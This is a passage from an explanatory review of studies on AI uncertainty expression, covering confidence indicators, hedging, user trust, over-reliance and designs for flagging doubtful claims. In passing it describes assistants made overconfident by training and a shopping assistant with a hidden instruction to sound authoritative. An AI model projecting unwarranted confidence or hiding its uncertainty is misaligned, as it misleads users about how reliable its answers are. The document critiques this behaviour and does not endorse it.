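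The researchers then told people whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't, and the kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence indicators and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should prefer cautious indicators. But high confidence had raised trust at the start, so part of the larger drop may have been a return to the same level.

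Asking people how they want confidence expressed can give a misleading answer. Most of the eight people interviewed said they preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, before participants learned the right answer, they gave percentages the lowest trust scores and labels the highest. One possible reason is that low confidence was shown as 30%, which may sound worse than the label "low confidence".

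The interviewees also disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer followed a source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. If some users take "85%" to mean "already checked", even a well-calibrated figure could lead them to skip a check they need.

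### Whether access to AI stops people saying "I don't know"

In 2026 several news outlets reported that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, based on *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

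Some participants could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that usually got these questions wrong. In the first experiment it answered live, and in the others people saw one of three answers it had given earlier. In the paid versions, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer.

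| Study | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: saved advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: payment reminder at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The effect was large and appeared every time. It persisted when people were paid small amounts, and it didn't depend on their choosing to ask for advice. In the second study, unpaid participants' average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

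The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines accurate figures from different experiments, so no single group of people produced all of them. The share of people declining fell from 44% to 3% in Study 1b, confidence rose in Study 2, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9% in Studies 2 to 4 combined.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions this model would fail. Someone who has found chatbots useful and doesn't know what colour the turtle was could reasonably take the advice. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with a mostly reliable assistant.

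The fall in right answers is harder to excuse, because it means some people missed questions they could have got right alone. In the paid version of Study 2, people with AI advice lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for people without it. Either group could have avoided losing money by declining every question.

The study can't show whether hedging would help, because the saved answers were all flat statements, such as a claim that the turtle was yellow with black patterns. No group received "I think it was yellow" or "I don't know". The researchers also counted a tentative reply such as "green?" as an answer, so some of the people who stopped declining to answer may still have expressed doubt. A version with hedged advice would test whether users are more willing to admit ignorance when the assistant does.

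### Choosing between too many hedges and too few

A company or developer choosing a default has to weigh the errors that hedging prevents against the correct answers it leads people to reject. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured both effects in a shared task where people could accept or reject an AI partner's contributions.

When the researchers put hedges on exactly the contributions that were wrong, people accepted 34% of them instead of 59%, and acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. The researchers then placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, as a real product would have to, which put 29 hedges on wrong contributions and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong contributions fell by only 16 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the correct contributions that were hedged fell by 37 points, from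 87% to 49%.

A short calculation shows when such hedges are worth having. Let $q$ be the share of hedges that fall on wrong answers, $w$ the drop in acceptance when a hedged answer is wrong, and $r$ the drop when it is right. If accepting a right answer is worth 1 point and accepting a wrong one costs $k$ points, hedging improves the result when

$$k > \frac{(1-q)\,r}{q\,w}$$

The table applies this to the hedges above and to the ones in Kim and colleagues' study, where agreeing with the AI counts as accepting its answer.

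| Hedges | Share on wrong answers | Drop for wrong answers | Drop for right answers | Worth having if $k$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed exactly on errors | 100% | 25 points | – | 0 |
| Placed by the AI's own uncertainty | 69% | 16 points | 37 points | 1.05 |
| First-person, placed at random | 50% | 8 points | 3 points | 0.36 |
| Impersonal, placed at random | 50% | 15 points | 12 points | 0.77 |

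These figures are rough because several of the drops are uncertain. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the AI's own hedges do slightly more harm than good. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, as a wrong drug dose might, all four kinds are worth having.

Random hedges did better than hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, which seems odd. A likely reason is that Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, so a hedge on a right answer often led them to check it and then accept it anyway. In that case, the main drawback of hedging is the extra time it takes. People spent about 11 seconds longer on questions with a first-person hedge (a difference that could be due to chance) and 23 seconds longer on those with an impersonal one. Hedging by default therefore makes more sense in a product whose users can easily check answers than in one whose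 users can't, such as a voice assistant in a car.

Critics of frequent hedging also say that users will learn to ignore it. That is plausible, but these experiments were too short to test it. Kim and colleagues' participants answered eight questions, and Warren and colleagues' saw only one answer. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks and check whether a "probably" still made them look things up.

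Some evidence suggests that confident wording raises trust and makes people more willing to use a system, whether or not that trust is warranted. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which a confident tone raised trust even in wrong answers, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that the problem also occurs in languages other than English. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, high-confidence indicators generally led to more favourable first impressions. Human raters' preference for confident replies is also one suspected reason that training makes assistants overconfident.

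But people's preferences can change once they learn whether an answer was right. When Warren and colleagues revealed that an answer was wrong, people's overall impression of the chatbot fell by 1.85 points on the five-point scale, compared with a gain of 0.43 points when the answer was right. One interviewee said he would be "very mad" about a confident error and would probably stop using AI. A company that asks for a rating right after each answer will mostly measure first impressions, which favour confidence. Asking again a week later, when some users have discovered the errors, could produce a different ranking.

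People don't seem to dislike hedges in themselves. Kim and colleagues found that impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's wish to use the system. Annotators in the MetaFaith study also preferred the more faithful hedges, although they chose only between hedged replies. A company worried about annoying its users could therefore try placing hedges better instead of removing them.

### What users know about the settings

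How people should interpret an unhedged answer depends partly on the assistant's settings. An unhedged "1952" is a better sign that the date is right if the assistant normally hedges than if its instructions forbid hedging. Users would have to know which instructions apply to take this into account.

None of the experiments above measured how many people change an assistant's default settings. Warren and colleagues come closest with a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Most said it was important to know when an AI isn't confident on serious subjects such as health (79%), but fewer said so for games and role-play (42%). Asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched the web or looked at the AI's sources.

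If few people ask for a confidence rating even once, probably few have written a standing request for hedges, though the survey didn't cover that. The companies that run the assistants could count such requests in their records. Until they publish figures, it seems safest to assume that most users see the default behavior.

Users usually can't see a developer's instruction to sound confident, and they may not suspect that one exists. Kim and colleagues asked 186 participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. A majority, 102, said it couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Ten said the question was difficult. Only three suggested that the AI was programmed to hedge when some certainty score was low. A few others mentioned avoiding liability, a rule against giving medical advice, or an attempt to seem more human.

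So most people took the wording as information about the question. Participants weren't asked why the other answers were unhedged, but people who reason this way would probably assume that an unhedged answer meant the AI had found a clear answer. One participant wrote that they usually assumed the AI was correct when it seemed confident. Customers could easily make the same assumption about the shopping assistant that had a hidden instruction to sound authoritative.

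Users who ask for no caveats are in a different position because they wrote the instruction themselves. They might remember it and distrust every unhedged answer, or forget it and take the missing hedges as a sign of certainty. None of these studies tested which happens. The closest evidence is about unhedged answers that appear alongside hedged ones, and it is mixed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people accepted 62% of the errors that the AI's hedges missed, compared with 56% when there were no hedges, which suggests they took a missing hedge as a sign that the answer was right. The first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' study had the opposite effect, making people more careful about unhedged answers too.

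An experiment could settle the question fairly directly. Half of the participants would switch off caveats at the start, and the rest would keep the default. Two weeks later, everyone would see the same answers, all without caveats, and estimate how likely they were to be right. If both groups gave similar estimates, those who had switched caveats off would not be allowing for their own instruction. Researchers could remind some of that group about the setting before they gave their estimates, to test whether forgetting was the reason. To reliably detect a difference as small as 56% versus 62%, the study would need about 1,050 judgements in each group, and more if each person gave several.

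A user who remembers telling an assistant not to hedge can still mislead someone else by sharing its answers. When the user copies an answer into an email, the custom instructions don't go with it, so the recipient can't tell that the sender had banned hedges. This could matter quite often, since 52% of the people in Warren and colleagues' survey said they check AI answers for accuracy before sharing them, which suggests that they do share them.

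### Controls and notices

Clark and colleagues proposed one remedy, a visible setting for uncertainty, so that users wouldn't have to remember an old instruction. The label would need careful wording because people interpret the word "confidence" in many ways. "Warn me when an answer may be wrong" is clearer than "Confidence: high", which could mean either a confident tone or accurate answers.

A control in a menu helps only people who open the menu. A notice next to the answer, such as "Caveats are off", would be visible to everyone who had turned caveats off, including those who had forgotten doing so. Customers using an outside developer's product could see a similar notice if the developer had restricted expressions of doubt, though developers might not want to display it.

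None of the experiments here tested such notices. The nearest comparison is the general warning that AI can make mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites work by Metzger and colleagues which found that disclaimers about a model's limits can reduce excessive trust. It also points out that every major platform carries these warnings, yet users still often accept wrong answers. A permanent "Caveats are off" notice could become just as easy to overlook.

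A notice that appears only on doubtful answers might avoid that problem. The assistant would answer without hedging, as the user asked, and a small mark would appear beside any answer it would normally have hedged. The product would need a reasonable estimate of the model's internal confidence, and false alarms would still lead people to reject some correct answers.

Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT has described an interface that lets ordinary users look inside a model's neural network before the chatbot responds. In principle, such a tool could show how a hidden instruction affects an assistant's manner, but users would have to learn what the display means.

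### Marking individual claims

A long answer can contain both reliable and doubtful statements, so a single score for the whole answer may not show which parts need checking. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold. *U-Lens* (2026) presents a tool to help users manage uncertainty in long answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how detailed the marking should be. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it in one of these forms:

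| Form | What participants saw | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A bar with one uncertainty score | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Reasoning steps | A diagram with a score for each argument for or against the answer | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking of outside sources |
| Single words | Darker red behind words the model was less sure of | More agreement with the AI |

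None of the three reliably made people's answers more accurate, and more detail didn't make people more cautious. Those who saw a score for each reasoning step did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. Those who saw marked words agreed with the AI more often.

The word-level result may be partly due to how the researchers calculated the scores. They used the probability of each word, which can be low because another word would have done as well. In "Langgaard passed away in 1952", the model might give "passed" a low probability because "died" is more common, even if it gives the date a high one. A reader who sees red on words like "passed" and none on "1952" may conclude that the date is correct. The researchers also used a different method and display for each form, so the study can't separate the effect of detail from the effect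 of design.

The idea has worked better in some other studies. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, colour showed how factual each part of an answer was, which made the answer easier to check and increased people's trust. In another study they cite, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers, the same trade-off as with hedges in words.

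For now, the simplest way to mark a single claim as uncertain may be to hedge in the sentence itself, as in "he died in 1952, though I'm not sure of the year". This needs no new interface, and the hedge stays with the answer when someone copies it.

Linking each doubtful claim to a source would also let the reader check it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred sources that quoted the relevant passage, because these took less effort to check than a bare link. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim only weakly, so a designer should test whether people open the source and notice when it doesn't back up the claim.
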